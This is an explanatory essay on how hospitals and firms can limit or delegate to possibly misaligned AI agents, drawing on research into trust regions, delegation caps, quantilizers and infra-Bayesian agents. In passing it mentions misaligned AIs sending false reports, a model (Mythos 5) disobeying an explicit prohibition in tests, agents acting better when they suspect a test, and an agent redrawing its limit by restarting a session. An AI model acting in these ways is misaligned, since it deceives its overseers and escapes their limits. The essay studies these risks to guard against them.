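As a hospital becomes less cautious, it should delegate first in the groups whose success rate is nearest one half. For the 60 percent group, the ratio of best-case gain to worst-case loss is 1/(2H − 1), where H is the upper limit on the estimates, so a lower H gives a better ratio. But H can't be lower than the group's success rate p, because the estimates must average p. The ratio can therefore approach 5 to 1 when p = 0.6 but only 1.25 to 1 when p = 0.9. Groups with success rates below one half mirror those above it.

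Fudenberg and Liang's own example has three age groups with success rates of 4/9, 7/10 and 1/10. Their formulas imply that the hospital stops delegating the oldest group, with the 1/10 rate, when η reaches 0.56, the middle group at 0.71 and the youngest at 0.9. The hospital needs only the base rates to put the groups in this order. If a wrong treatment does more harm than a right one does good, the threshold moves (to 75 percent if the harm is three times the good) and the order can change.

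### Taking advice from an AI

Many hospitals would rather have the AI advise a doctor than choose patients itself. In *Robust Trust*, Dworczak and Smolin (2026) ask how the doctor should use the advice. They assume a known probability α that the AI is aligned and reports its estimate truthfully. If it is misaligned, it can report anything. The doctor picks the rule for acting on reports that maximizes α × (expected payoff from truthful reports) + (1 − α) × (lowest expected payoff from any way of misreporting).

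Dworczak and Smolin prove that the best rule has a trust region, a range of reports that the doctor takes at face value. The doctor treats any report outside it as the closest acceptable one. In their main example, a doctor decides whether to order more tests for a patient who is equally likely beforehand to be sick or healthy, and both kinds of mistake are equally bad. With α = 0.75, the trust region runs from 36 to 64 percent. If the AI reports a 99 percent chance of illness, the doctor reads it as 64 percent and orders tests only if the other evidence alone puts the chance at 36 percent or more. Even with α = 0.99, the doctor should read a report of 99 percent as 92 percent.

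A misaligned AI has the most influence through extreme reports, so this is less overcautious than it looks. If missing an illness is the worse mistake, the region shifts upward, so the doctor believes high reports more readily and low ones less readily. The doctor also has no reason to show the AI the other evidence, since a misaligned AI could use it to mislead more effectively.

When there are only two possibilities, such as sick and healthy, advice is worthless in the worst case if α is one half or less, because a misaligned AI can send false reports often enough to cancel the true ones. With more possibilities, it has to divide its false reports among more answers. If there are four possible illnesses and an aligned AI always names the right one, advice can be worth having whenever α is above one quarter, provided the doctor's decision is sensitive enough to use it.

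Someone making a yes-or-no decision with no other evidence does best by trusting every report or none. In the group where 60 percent benefit, full trust in a perfectly informed AI yields 0.6 if it is aligned and −0.4 if it isn't, so it beats treating everyone only if α, the probability that the AI is aligned, is above 0.6. Fixing the treatment rate at 60 percent raises the result with a misaligned AI to −0.2 and lowers the required α to 0.5.

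A hospital is unlikely to know α exactly. A maximin hospital that knows only that α lies between 0.7 and 0.95 can use 0.7, because a higher chance of alignment never lowers the value of any rule.

### Putting probabilities on the agent's values

Herrmann, Qian and colleagues (2025), in *A Decision-Theoretic Approach for Managing Misalignment*, go further and have the principal assign probabilities to what the agent believes and values. The principal compares the expected payoff of delegating with that of deciding alone, and does not use a worst case in the calculation.

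In one example, Alice can open a box that contains −5, 3 or 8 with equal probability, so opening it is worth 2 on average. Bob can rule out one of the wrong values before deciding, but his own payoff is Alice's plus 4 or minus 3, each with probability one half. Bob's choices earn Alice an average of 1.92 over the 12 possible cases, so she should decide for herself. An unbiased Bob would earn her 2.33, so she should delegate if she thinks there is more than a 20 percent chance that Bob is unbiased.

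That calculation covers a single known decision. Herrmann and colleagues show that being willing to delegate whatever the decision requires far more. Even if the agent shares the principal's values, she must trust its expectations completely, meaning that whenever she learns that it expects some quantity to be at least t, she must also expect that quantity to be at least t. If their values may differ, the agent must strictly prefer every act that she strictly prefers once she learns what it believes and values.

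They illustrate the difference with bets on rain. The principal thinks rain is 50 percent likely. The agent will say either 60 or 40 percent, and she believes it is so underconfident that it always rains after "60" and never after "40". She can safely let it decide on any ordinary bet on rain, because it will do at least as well as she would alone. But suppose someone offers a bet that counts only if the agent says 60 percent, costs 0.9, and pays 1 if it rains. She would accept, since she believes it can't lose. The agent would refuse, because at 60 percent it expects to lose 0.3. If she has to be willing to delegate every possible decision, one like this will eventually expose any disagreement between them.

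If a hospital has good evidence about an AI's choices for one drug, that evidence can justify delegating those choices to the AI, but it can't justify letting the AI run the pharmacy.

An agent may also be worth using because it has better options, an advantage Herrmann and colleagues call reach. In another example, Alice and Bob think alike, but she can reach three boxes and he can reach those and two better ones. The average result is 0.67 if she chooses and 1.9 if he does, so she gains by delegating even if he charges a fee of 1. If Bob's worst option were better than Alice's best, she should delegate to him even if he were trying to hurt her.

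Herrmann and colleagues also suggest alternating between delegating and deciding alone, and learning from the results. In their simulations this usually leads to the better choice, but they warn that it is poorly suited to high-stakes decisions.

### Is an adversary the right worst case?

The worst case in *Friend or Foe* occurs only if the data predict success as well as the limits allow, the AI knows exactly how the data predict it, and the AI uses this knowledge to do the hospital as much harm as possible. Misalignment is usually milder. For example, an AI might favor patients who are cheap to treat because its training rewarded low costs.

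Suppose the hospital mainly worries about an AI that chooses patients regardless of who would benefit. In the 60 percent group, such an AI's choices are worth 0.12 if it treats 60 percent of patients and 0.16 if it treats 80 percent. If q is the probability that the AI is like this and it is otherwise aligned with ideal data, unrestricted data are worth 0.6 − 0.48q and the 75 percent limit is worth 0.4 − 0.24q. When q is below 5/6, both are better than treating everyone, and unrestricted data are the better of the two. Limiting the data withholds useful information, so it is worthwhile only if the AI may actively choose the wrong patients, not if it is merely careless.

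Dworczak and Smolin reply that one can plan for an adversary without expecting one. The doctor can't rule out any report from a misaligned AI, and a rule that performs acceptably under the worst report will do so under any other. This is a good reason to calculate the worst case, but it doesn't determine how much weight to give it. A hospital that thinks a hostile AI is very unlikely has little reason to set η at two thirds, unless the harm would be much worse than the −1 in the model. Fudenberg and Liang leave partly aligned AIs to future work, along with cases where the AI is hostile but the data happen to be harmless.

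In another respect their worst case is too mild, because it assumes the misaligned AI still treats exactly the share of patients it was told to treat and uses only the data it was given. Mythos 5 sometimes disobeyed an explicit prohibition in the tests by Järviniemi and colleagues, so a hospital that wants the guarantee has to count the patients on the AI's list before anyone treats them, and keep the other records where the AI can't reach them.

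## A head office limiting a biased manager without a prior

A head office often knows roughly how a manager's wishes differ from its own, whereas the hospital did not know whether its AI shared its goals. But the head office knows much less about the conditions the manager will face. Suppose the packaging firm opens a branch in a new country and lets a local manager, who can see how strong demand is, decide how much to invest. The head office can't see demand, and it has no prior (a probability distribution for demand) because it has never sold there. It does know that the manager enjoys running a big branch and will want to invest more than the head office would.

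The head office can't pay the manager for choosing well. It can only choose the delegation set, which is the set of amounts the manager may invest. Let θ, between 0 and 1, be the amount in millions of pounds that the head office would want invested if it could see the market. The manager wants θ + b, where b is the manager's bias. If the manager invests a, the head office loses (a − θ)² and the manager loses (a − θ − b)², so the manager picks the permitted amount closest to θ + b. Because the losses are squared, an error of 0.4 is four times as bad as an error of 0.2.

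### Caps when the office has a prior

Economists have worked on this problem since the 1970s, mostly for a head office that has a prior. *Benefiting from Bias* (Ball and Gao, 2023) traces the results to Bengt Holmström, who proved in 1977 that the best delegation set is an interval if every θ is equally likely and the bias is constant. The interval ends in a cap, which should equal the average amount the head office would want in the markets where the cap binds. If the cap starts to bind at θ̂, then θ̂ + b = E[θ | θ ≥ θ̂].

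For a bias of 0.2, the cap is 0.8. The manager invests freely when θ is below 0.6 and invests 0.8 in every stronger market. The head office's expected loss is 0.029, compared with 0.04 if it sets no limit and 0.083 if it fixes the investment at 0.5. A more biased manager should get a lower cap.

Later papers extended the result to many other distributions, but not all. *Random Cap* (Jia, 2026) gives a simple exception. Suppose the head office wants to invest either 0.4 or 0.9, with equal probability, and the manager always wants 0.1 more. If the office permits only those two amounts, the manager chooses the right one each time and the loss is zero. The best cap, 0.9, lets the manager invest 0.5 when the office wants 0.4, for an expected loss of 0.005. An office without a prior can't tell whether it faces a case like this.

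### A lottery over what the manager may do

*Delegation without Priors* (He, Li and colleagues, 2026) assumes that the head office knows the manager's bias and the range of θ but nothing about which values are likely. The office judges each rule by its largest expected loss at any θ. This is the minimax regret criterion, because the office would lose nothing if it could see θ, which makes its loss equal to its regret.

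If the manager's bias is 0.5 and the head office fixes the investment at 0.5, its largest regret is 0.25, which occurs when θ is 0 or 1. If the head office instead lets the manager invest anything from 0 to 1, the manager overinvests by 0.5 whenever θ is 0.5 or less, so the largest regret is also 0.25.

No other fixed set does better. If the manager invests the same amount in every market, that amount is at least 0.5 from the ideal at one end of the range. If the amount varies, the set normally lets the manager invest exactly the amount they want in some market, where the office then bears the full bias. The only exceptions are sets that lead the manager to invest more than 1.5, which are worse.

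The head office can do better by drawing the delegation set at random. In He and colleagues' example, with probability 1/3 it permits only an investment of 1/4, and with probability 2/3 it permits any investment from 1/2 to 1. The manager sees which set applies and then chooses from it.

| θ | Regret if only 1/4 is allowed | Regret if 1/2 to 1 is allowed | Expected regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1/16 | 1/4 | 1/48 + 8/48 = 3/16 |
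| 1/2 | 1/16 | 1/4 | 1/48 + 8/48 = 3/16 |
| 1 | 9/16 | 0 | 9/48 + 0 = 3/16 |

At every other θ the expected regret is lower, so the lottery reduces the largest regret from 0.25 to 0.1875. The lottery helps because the strict set produces high regret when demand is strong, while the generous set does so when demand is weak or middling.

### The default, the gap and the interval

The best possible lottery is more elaborate. He and colleagues prove that it always permits one low default amount, a₀ = b(1 − ½e^(1 − 1/b)). For a bias of b = 0.5, the default is about 0.408. The office never permits anything between 0.408 and 0.592, but it sometimes permits an interval above this gap, drawing both ends at random. The largest expected regret is a₀², or about 0.166.

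The gap keeps the manager at the default when demand is weakest (θ = 0). The manager then wants 0.5, which is 0.092 from both the default and the far side of the gap. The manager would prefer any option inside the gap to the default, and the head office, which wants 0, would lose more from it.

As demand grows, the manager becomes willing to leave the default for the interval. If every interval started at 0.592, the manager would leave the default as soon as θ rose slightly above 0, and the loss would increase from 0.166 to 0.35 whenever an interval was available. With a random lower end, the manager leaves the default for only some draws, and does so more often as θ rises. For instance, if the interval starts at 0.8, the manager leaves the default only when θ is above about 0.1.

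Randomness also substitutes for a price. A manager in a weak market would like to invest as though the market were strong, and an office that could use money might charge for larger investments. Here, a larger average investment comes with more uncertainty about the amount. This uncertainty hurts both sides because, with squared losses, expected loss is the squared error of the average plus the variance. Under the best rule, the average investment rises from 0.408 at θ = 0 to 0.75 at θ = 0.5, and the variance rises from 0 to 0.104. Both stay constant above θ = 0.5, where the manager already wants to invest 1, the most the head office could ever want.

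To show that no rule can guarantee a loss below 0.166, He and colleagues construct a distribution of markets under which every rule has at least that expected loss. For a bias of 0.5, θ is 0 with probability 0.18, 1 with probability 0.30, and otherwise between 0 and 0.5. For any point in that range, the average of all θ above it equals what the manager wants at that point. This is the condition for the best cap under a known prior. Here it holds at every point in the range instead of only one, so even an office that knew the distribution would have no reason to prefer one cap in the range to another.

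The lottery is much less useful when the bias is small, as the formula shows.

| Bias | Largest regret, best fixed rule | Largest regret, best lottery | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.040 | 0.039 | 2% |
| 0.3 | 0.090 | 0.081 | 9% |
| 0.5 | 0.250 | 0.166 | 33% |
| 0.7 | 0.250 | 0.223 | 11% |

If the manager's bias is 0.2, the office has little reason to use a lottery, because any fixed cap from 0.8 to 1 guarantees a regret of at most 0.04. The office might as well choose 0.8, which is also the best cap if all markets turn out to be equally likely.

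### Knowing the average

The firm may have a rough idea of average demand from trade statistics but not know how demand varies. Jia finds that the best rule in this case is a random cap. The office draws a cap and announces it, and the manager invests freely below it, with no default and no gap.

Suppose the amount the manager wants lies between 0 and 1 and averages 0.5, and the head office always wants 0.25 less, so in the weakest markets it would like to withdraw money. The best rule sets the cap at 0.75 half the time and at 0.25 about 7 percent of the time, and otherwise draws a cap between the two. This guarantees an expected loss of at most 0.054, compared with 0.0625 for the best fixed cap. If the office didn't know the average, the best random cap would guarantee an expected loss of at most 0.059.

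The expected loss under this rule falls in a straight line from 0.0625 when the manager wants 0.25 to about 0.054 at 0.5. The loss is never above this line, which reaches 0.037 at 1. The average loss therefore can't exceed the line's value at the average market, however demand is spread around it. A fixed cap has no such guarantee, because it performs badly under some distribution with the same average.

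The gap disappears because the average rules out a market that is almost always weak. The office can then let the manager do what they want when demand is low. But if the average is low enough, a random cap is no longer the best rule. In Jia's model, this happens when the average amount the manager wants is smaller than the bias.

An office with a full prior gains nothing from drawing a cap at random, because its expected loss is an average of the losses under each cap, and the best single cap does at least as well. In Jia's model, a random cap helps only because the office doesn't know the distribution.

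### A bias that grows with the market

The manager's bias may also depend on demand. McGovern, Napp and Zheng (2026), in *Prior-Free Delegation*, find that an office without a prior may then divide markets into up to three ranges. The office lets the manager choose freely where the bias is small, uses a lottery that varies with θ where the bias is larger, and uses the same lottery for every θ in the strongest markets. McGovern and colleagues worked independently of He and three co-authors, and the two teams then combined their results in *Delegation without Priors*.

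Suppose the manager wants 0.1 + 1.5θ, so the bias rises from 0.1 in the weakest market to 0.6 in the strongest. The formulas in *Prior-Free Delegation* imply that the office should leave the manager free until θ reaches 1/3, where the manager wants 0.6. It can do this by permitting everything from 0.1 to 0.6 and drawing a random cap above that. The largest expected loss is then 0.071, compared with 0.09 under a fixed cap of 0.7, so randomizing the cap again reduces it moderately.

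If the manager reacts too little to demand, the office may need a lottery even at the θ where both sides want the same amount. If the office offered that amount for certain, it would be too attractive to the manager at other values of θ, where the office wants an amount further from the middle.

### Not knowing what the manager wants

So far the head office has known what the manager wants in each market. In *Aligned Delegation* (working paper 2011, journal version 2014), Frankel assumes instead that the office knows how likely different markets are but not what the manager wants. The office therefore prepares for the worst preferences the manager could have.

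If there is only one decision, the office gives the manager no say. With several decisions, the office can link them. Suppose the manager runs two branches, and θ for each is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1. The office knows the manager's bias is constant, but it could be of any size and in either direction. The office should fix the total investment at 1 and let the manager divide it. If the branches have θ = 0.3 and 0.9, the manager invests 0.2 and 0.8 whatever the bias, because the bias affects only how much the manager wants to invest in total. Each branch gets 0.1 less than it should.

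If there are N branches and the manager sees all the markets before investing, this budget yields (N − 1)/N of the possible gain from delegation, which is half with two branches and 90 percent with ten. If the manager must decide on the first branch before seeing the second market, the budget yields only a quarter of the possible gain with two branches.

An office that knows even less about the manager has to be stricter. If it knows only that the manager, like the office, prefers to invest more where demand is stronger, the manager might use a budget to make the two investments nearly equal or very different. The office should then ask only which branch has the stronger market, and invest 2/3 there and 1/3 in the other. This captures a third of the gain.

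Frankel's budgets rely on the office knowing how likely different markets are. If both branches turn out to have θ = 0.9, a total of 1 leaves each 0.4 short. McGovern and colleagues show that an office that knows the manager's preferences but nothing about the markets or how they are related gains nothing by linking similar decisions. In the worst case all the markets are the same, so the office learns nothing by comparing them.

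The office may instead know the manager's favorite amount in every market but not what the manager would choose if that amount were unavailable. Alonso, Gan and Hu (2026), in *Robust Delegation*, find that the best delegation set in this case has no gaps, so it is an interval when the decision is a single number.

This seems to contradict He and colleagues, whose best rule requires a gap, but that gap works only if the manager picks the closest permitted amount. Suppose the office permits 0.408 and anything from 0.8 to 1, and the manager wants 0.5. A manager who dislikes having too much and too little money equally picks 0.408. One who hates having too little might pick 0.8, which at θ = 0 would raise the office's loss from 0.166 to 0.64. If the office fills the gap, the manager picks 0.5, for a loss of 0.25. Alonso and colleagues also compare only fixed sets, and He and colleagues' best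 fixed rules have no gaps either.

Limits can do more damage when a decision has several parts. *Robust Delegation* (Alonso, Gan and Hu, 2025), a talk on the same project, gives an example in which the two sides agree on some parts of a decision and disagree on others. Limiting the disputed parts may lead the delegate to make worse choices on the rest. If the agreed parts sufficiently outnumber the disputed ones, the best policy is to impose no limits. If a buyer sets a strict price cap, for instance, the delegate could accept poorer quality or later delivery to meet it.

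An office that can put probabilities on the manager's bias faces an easier problem. Tanner (2018), in *Optimal Delegation Under Unknown Bias*, finds that giving every manager the same cap is best if the principal's losses grow steeply enough with the size of the error. Before choosing a rule, a firm needs to decide whether it is ignorant about the market, the delegate's goal, or the delegate's second choices. A gap helps when the firm is ignorant about the market, but can backfire when it is ignorant about the delegate's second choices.

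### Limits for AI agents

Firms already use similar spending rules, letting staff buy routine items up to a fixed amount and requiring approval for larger purchases. He and colleagues point to large investment projects, which must pass a review before the firm commits large sums. One version of their rule resembles this review. The head office draws the lower end of the interval at random and announces it, and the manager either keeps the default or applies for more. The office then approves or refuses the application by lottery, and an approved manager chooses freely within the interval. The manager must see the lower end before applying, because otherwise the decision to apply would depend on the average draw.

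A firm could program this for an AI purchasing agent in an afternoon, drawing the limits when the agent starts and enforcing them through the payment system. It is harder to commit to the draw in advance and then stick to it. Under the simple lottery, the agent may find a booming market when it can invest only 1/4. Any employee who hears about this will want to raise the limit. If the firm usually agrees, the agent in effect has no limit, and the guarantee no longer holds. The approval lottery is even harder to defend because it is as likely to refuse a good request as a bad one.

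The agent must also have no way to draw again, such as closing the session and starting another. The other side shouldn't be able to learn the limit and adjust its behavior, because the lottery protects the firm only if market conditions don't depend on the draw. Because 3/16 is an average over draws, a firm that makes one large investment may still lose 9/16. It can rely on the average only if it makes many decisions of similar size.

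The firm needs to know less about the bias than the basic model suggests. He and colleagues prove that the same rule is best if the head office knows only an upper limit on the bias, even if the bias varies with the market in unknown ways. The firm could estimate that limit by having an experienced buyer review past purchases and record the largest overspend. That estimate may not hold for the vendor's next model, or for an agent that behaves better when it suspects a test.

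The direction of the bias matters more. The model doesn't cover an agent that sometimes buys too much and sometimes too little, or one that pursues some unrelated goal. It also assumes that the agent reliably picks the permitted amount closest to its own ideal. Experiments are needed to find out whether language models respond to limits this way, and a firm that doesn't know has good reason to avoid gaps in the permitted amounts.

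A firm might also want a gap in the permitted amounts to make an AI agent search for information. The agent often has to search before it knows what to buy, and it may settle for a safe middle option to save effort. Ball and Gao study a delegate for whom learning about the market takes effort. If its bias is small, the best delegation set has a cap and excludes amounts around the one the delegate would choose without searching. This leaves the delegate worse off if it stays uninformed, so it searches harder. The firm would have to know that the agent dislikes effort and responds to this pressure, and it would also need a prior for the market.

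For most purchasing agents, a fixed cap is the sensible choice. If the agent's bias is at most a fifth of the range of amounts the firm might want, a fixed cap comes within 2 percent of the best possible guarantee, and the firm doesn't have to justify a random one. If the bias could be around half the range, a randomly drawn cap cuts the largest expected loss by a third compared with a fixed cap, but a firm that distrusts its agent that much might do better to send someone to look at the market.

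## Telling the delegate itself to guard against the worst case

A cap limits what a delegate may do but doesn't specify how it should choose among the options that remain. The firm could also order it to follow maximin, which means choosing the option whose worst result is best. But a firm that uses maximin to choose its own instructions may still have good reason to give its delegate a different order, because the other side may react to the order itself.

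### A cautious driver in Chicken

In the version of Chicken that Sauerberg and Oesterheld use, drivers who both dare get −9 each, and drivers who both swerve get 3 each. If only one dares, that driver gets 5 and the other gets 1. A maximin delegate compares −9, the worst result of daring, with 1, the worst result of swerving, and swerves. Randomizing doesn't help, because a delegate that dares with probability p gets 1 − 10p on average against an opponent who dares.

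Two maximin delegates both swerve and get 3 points each, which is more than the 2.67 they would average in the equilibrium where each driver dares with probability 1/6. Swerving is also the better choice against any opponent who dares more than one time in six. Against an opponent who is sure to swerve, it earns 2 points less than daring.

The delegate does worse under this order once the opponent learns of it. An opponent who knows the delegate will swerve gets 5 by daring and only 3 by swerving, so the opponent dares and the delegate gets 1. The order still guarantees the delegate its minimum payoff, but the opponent can exploit the delegate's caution.

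Now suppose the opponent will read the order and then do whatever is best for itself. If the principal orders the delegate to dare, the opponent will swerve, because it gets 1 by swerving and −9 by daring, and the principal will get 5. A principal who chooses orders by maximin will therefore tell the delegate to dare. If the opponent might be unable to read the order, or might already have been ordered to dare, the worst result of daring is −9 again and the principal should order the delegate to swerve.

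### A pessimist with a mentor

Unlike the drivers, who know every payoff, a purchasing agent has to learn what its actions lead to, and nobody can list everything that might go wrong. Cohen and Hutter (2020), in *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism*, define an idealized agent for this situation. It starts with a list of world-models, each describing how the world responds to actions, and updates their probabilities by Bayes' rule. At each step it takes the most probable models until their combined probability exceeds a threshold β, such as 95 percent. It then chooses the plan with the highest expected reward under the worst of those models.

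Such an agent would rarely try anything new, so it also has a mentor, such as an experienced buyer, who can choose an action for it. To decide whether to ask, the agent draws one world-model and one guess about the mentor's policy at random from its current beliefs, and uses them to calculate how well the mentor would do. It defers to the mentor if that value exceeds its own worst-case value by more than a random margin, or if its own worst-case value is 0, the lowest possible.

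The main safety theorem is about an event E that has never happened, such as the agent paying a forged invoice. Nobody has to describe E to the agent. The probability that the agent never causes E for the first time is at least

1 − (1 − β)/(c_E w(μ)).

Here μ is the true world-model and w(μ) is its initial probability. The product c_E w(μ) is the initial probability of another model, μ_E, which matches μ until E happens and gives no reward after that.

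The proof depends on μ_E, which no evidence can distinguish from the true model μ until E happens. Until then, their probabilities stay in the same ratio c_E. The probability of μ is unlikely to fall far below its starting value, so if β is high enough, μ_E probably stays among the models the agent considers. Under μ_E, an action that causes E is worth 0, so the agent does something else or asks the mentor.

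The threshold may have to be extreme. If μ_E starts with a probability of one in a million, a 99 percent guarantee requires β = 0.99999999. Cohen and Hutter suggest letting the mentor make all the choices for a while, which raises the probability of the true model. But this leaves the ratio c_E unchanged, so the agent still needs a β very close to 1 to avoid disasters it considers far-fetched.

Cohen and Hutter also prove that the agent eventually does at least as well as its mentor and that the probability of asking falls to zero. They assume that the true world and the mentor's policy are both on the agent's lists, and that true rewards stay above some positive minimum. They give no bound on how long either result takes, and the calculations are feasible only for very simple sets of models. The safety theorem doesn't cover harm that has happened before or harm the mentor causes.

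Later work makes the need for a mentor clearer. Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024), in *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*, prove that in general an algorithm either keeps asking its mentor or is almost certain to cause a catastrophe. But they also give an algorithm that asks less and less and still avoids catastrophe nearly as well as the mentor, provided the mentor's policy is of a kind that an algorithm could learn if mistakes were harmless. They score an agent by multiplying together its chances of avoiding catastrophe in each round. This standard is demanding, because an agent that is 99.9 percent safe each night has only a 37 percent chance of getting through 1,000 nights. *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (2025) assumes that the agent never observes these chances and learns only from the mentor's answers, since in practice people see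 whether a disaster happened but not how likely it was.

*RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* (2024) applies pessimism to a common safeguard, which penalizes an agent for departing from a model of what a trusted person would do. The paper changes the rule in its title to "Don't do anything I might never do". An ordinary model rules out an action only when the evidence shows that the person would never take it. With high probability, a pessimistic model never overestimates how likely the person is to take an action, and it assigns the leftover probability to asking for help.

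For the packaging firm, all of this means that somebody has to answer the phone at three in the morning, at least at first.

### Drawing from the best tenth

Jessica Taylor proposed the quantilizer, an agent that starts with a trusted distribution of actions, such as the ways human buyers handle a purchase. It ranks these actions by expected payoff, keeps the best fraction q of the distribution, and draws one action at random from that part. It needs neither a mentor on call nor a list of world-models that includes the true one.

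Write D(a) for the probability of action a under the trusted distribution, Q(a) for its probability under the quantilizer, and c(a) ≥ 0 for any harm that the payoff leaves out. Keeping only a fraction q and rescaling it to add up to 1 multiplies the probability of an action by at most 1/q, so Q(a) ≤ D(a)/q. Multiplying by c(a) and adding up over all actions gives

Σ Q(a)c(a) ≤ (1/q) Σ D(a)c(a).

The expected harm is therefore at most 1/q times that of the trusted distribution, or ten times at q = 0.1. Suppose one human purchase in 10,000 does £1 million of damage, an average of £100 per purchase. A 0.1-quantilizer does at most £1,000 of damage per purchase on average. An agent that maximizes its payoff might do £1 million of damage every time, if the damaging action looks best. MIRI's *New paper* (2015), in which the Machine Intelligence Research Institute announced Taylor's work, adds that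 quantilizing is optimal among strategies that limit harm in this way.

Quantilizing is a form of maximin. Carey (2019), in *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?*, looks for the strategy with the best guaranteed performance when hidden harm can take any form, provided that it averages at most k under the trusted distribution. Suppose human buyers' visible payoffs are spread evenly from 0 to 40, in thousands of pounds. A quantilizer that samples from the top fraction q of the buyers' choices guarantees 40 − 20q − k/q. If k is 0.2, the best q is 0.1 and the guarantee is 36, compared with 19.8 for copying the buyers. If k is 5, the best q is 0.5 and the guarantee falls to 20, compared with 15 for copying. Once k reaches 20, the firm does best by copying its buyers.

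These figures assume that the effects missing from the payoff are all harmful. Carey proves that if the missing effects can be hugely beneficial but only moderately harmful, either copying people or maximizing the stated payoff gives a better guarantee. If the possible benefits and harms are both unlimited, only copying gives any guarantee.

Carey also tested quantilizers on three simulated tasks with misleading rewards. In one, a robot that was supposed to move forward was rewarded for leaning forward, and a maximizing agent leaned until it fell over. A quantilizer based on the top 1 percent of human demonstrations did much better than an agent that copied all of them. In the other two tasks, a car on a hill and a pinball game, quantilizers beat the maximizer but did somewhat worse than plain copying. This happened in pinball even though it was the only task that met the conditions for the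 theoretical guarantee, so approximating a quantilizer from a few hundred or a few thousand demonstrations can lose much of its advantage.

A firm could get the same bound more simply by drawing ten plans from the trusted distribution and using the best one. Each plan is then at most ten times as likely to be used as it is to come up in a single draw.

The bound weakens if the agent quantilizes each message separately. If harm requires three particular moves in a row, the agent could be 10 × 10 × 10 = 1,000 times as likely as a human buyer to make them. Drawing one plan for the whole night keeps the factor at ten. *Quantilal Control for Finite MDPs* extends the method to decisions with many steps and gives an efficient algorithm for finding the best policy. MIRI warned in its announcement that ordinary quantilizers do badly in repeated games and that much depends on the choice of trusted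 distribution. If the firm's buyers have occasionally taken bribes, their records are a poor choice.

### Hypotheses that leave gaps

Cohen and Hutter's theorem requires the true world to be on the agent's list. In *Introduction To The Infra-Bayesianism Sequence*, Alexander Appel (writing as Diffractor) and Vanessa Kosoy object that this is unrealistic, because the world contains the agent itself and may contain more complex agents. Their alternative, infra-Bayesianism, uses hypotheses that describe only part of the world, such as "every other digit is 0". Each hypothesis is a set of probability distributions, and the agent maximizes its lowest expected payoff over the set.

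In repeated Chicken, an agent might hypothesize that the opponent's probability of daring varies arbitrarily but never exceeds 0.1. Daring is then worth at least 3.6 and swerving at least 2.8, so an agent that learns this regularity will dare. If the opponent starts daring more often, that hypothesis is false. The agent can then fall back on the hypothesis that the opponent may do anything, under which it can guarantee itself only 1.

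Infra-Bayesianism also changes how the agent learns, so that it doesn't break its own plans, as other agents that use sets of probabilities can. Suppose an agent sees a fair coin land and then says "heads" or "tails". In one possible world, it earns 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. In the other, it earns 0.5 after tails whatever it says, but after heads it earns 1 for the wrong answer and 0 for the right one. Before the coin lands, the best plan is to say "tails" every time, which guarantees an average of 0.5, while answering correctly every time guarantees only 0.25.

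Once the coin has landed heads, though, either answer could earn 0, so the agent seems to have no reason to keep to its plan. An infra-Bayesian agent does have a reason, because it also counts what it would have earned had the coin landed tails. That amount, weighted by one half, is 0.5 in the first world and 0.25 in the second. With these amounts included, "tails" again guarantees 0.5 and "heads" 0.25. The drawback is that the agent's choice depends partly on things that can no longer happen.

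In *Regret Bounds for Robust Online Decision Making*, Appel and Kosoy (2025) measure an agent's regret against the best payoff that the true hypothesis guarantees. For one class of problems with linear structure, they prove that total regret over T rounds grows roughly in proportion to √T, so a hundred times as many rounds cuts the average regret per round to about a tenth. The theorem assumes that at least one hypothesis on the agent's list is true, which is easier to satisfy when hypotheses can leave some things unspecified.

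Their algorithm isn't computationally efficient. *On the Computational Tractability of Robust Bandits* (Kosoy and Pathak, 2026) gives an efficient algorithm with similar regret for a special case. It also shows that several slightly more general cases are NP-hard, so these probably have no efficient solution.

*Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness* (Aryal, Banerjee and colleagues, 2026) presents the first working infra-Bayesian learning agent, built for very small problems. In one test, the agent chooses between two options that each pay 1 or 0. The chance of getting 1 can change every round, between 0.3 and 0.7 for the first option and between 0.4 and 0.8 for the second. The agent always chooses the second, even if the first keeps paying more. Aryal and colleagues defend this because an adversary could make the first option look attractive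 and then worsen it as soon as the agent switched. But a firm may not want to keep paying one supplier more for that protection when another has been cheaper for a year.

In another test, one option paid 1 point in 70 percent of rounds and the other in 30 percent. In risky worlds, the 70 percent option also sometimes lost the agent 1,000 points. The infra-Bayesian agent did not assign a probability to being in a risky world, while an ordinary Bayesian agent started with an estimate of that probability.

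| Share of risky worlds | Agent | Catastrophe rate | Median regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | Infra-Bayesian | 4% | 9.6 |
| 99% | Bayesian, expecting 99% | 4% | 9.6 |
| 99% | Bayesian, expecting 1% | 65% | 609.6 |
| 1% | Infra-Bayesian | 0% | 39.6 |
| 1% | Bayesian, expecting 1% | 1.5% | 0.4 |

The infra-Bayesian agent was far safer than a Bayesian agent with the wrong probability, but no safer in mostly risky worlds than one with the right probability. In mostly safe worlds, its caution led to high regret. Even if each catastrophe there carried a one-time penalty of 1,000 points, the Bayesian agent would have lost about 15 points per run on average, much less than the infra-Bayesian agent's regret.

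The framework can also help with an opponent who reads the agent's policy. Aryal and colleagues tried Newcomb's problem, in which an open box contains 1 and a predictor puts 10 in a closed box only if it expects the agent to take the closed box alone. Once the boxes are filled, taking both always yields 1 more. The agent still took only the closed box whenever the predictor was more than 55 percent accurate, because it compared whole policies, and agents that take only the closed box usually find the 10. By the same reasoning, an agent playing Chicken should dare if it knows that its opponent will read its policy and swerve to avoid a crash.

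### Writing "assume the worst" in a prompt

Most firms will use a language model and write something like "assume the worst" in its instructions. Research on how models choose under uncertainty gives some reason to doubt that this instruction will make the model follow maximin.

In *Sparks of Rationality*, Tak, Banayeeanzade and colleagues (2026) offered models choices between sure amounts and gambles. Their detailed results come from Qwen3-4B, a small model run with step-by-step reasoning switched on. When the prompt stated the odds, the model almost always chose the option with the higher expected value. It also strongly preferred betting on known odds to betting on unknown ones, without any instruction to be cautious.

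A prompt that told models to feel mild fear made them stop gambling, however good the odds. Qwen3-4B also rejected every 50–50 bet with a possible loss, and milder wording did not reliably reduce the effect. These choices fit maximin, since the sure amount is always better than the gamble's worst result. But a model that refused every gamble would give the same answers. To tell the two apart, a firm could offer its model a choice between a sure 5 and a gamble that pays either 6 or 20. A maximin agent would take the gamble because even its worst result is better than 5.

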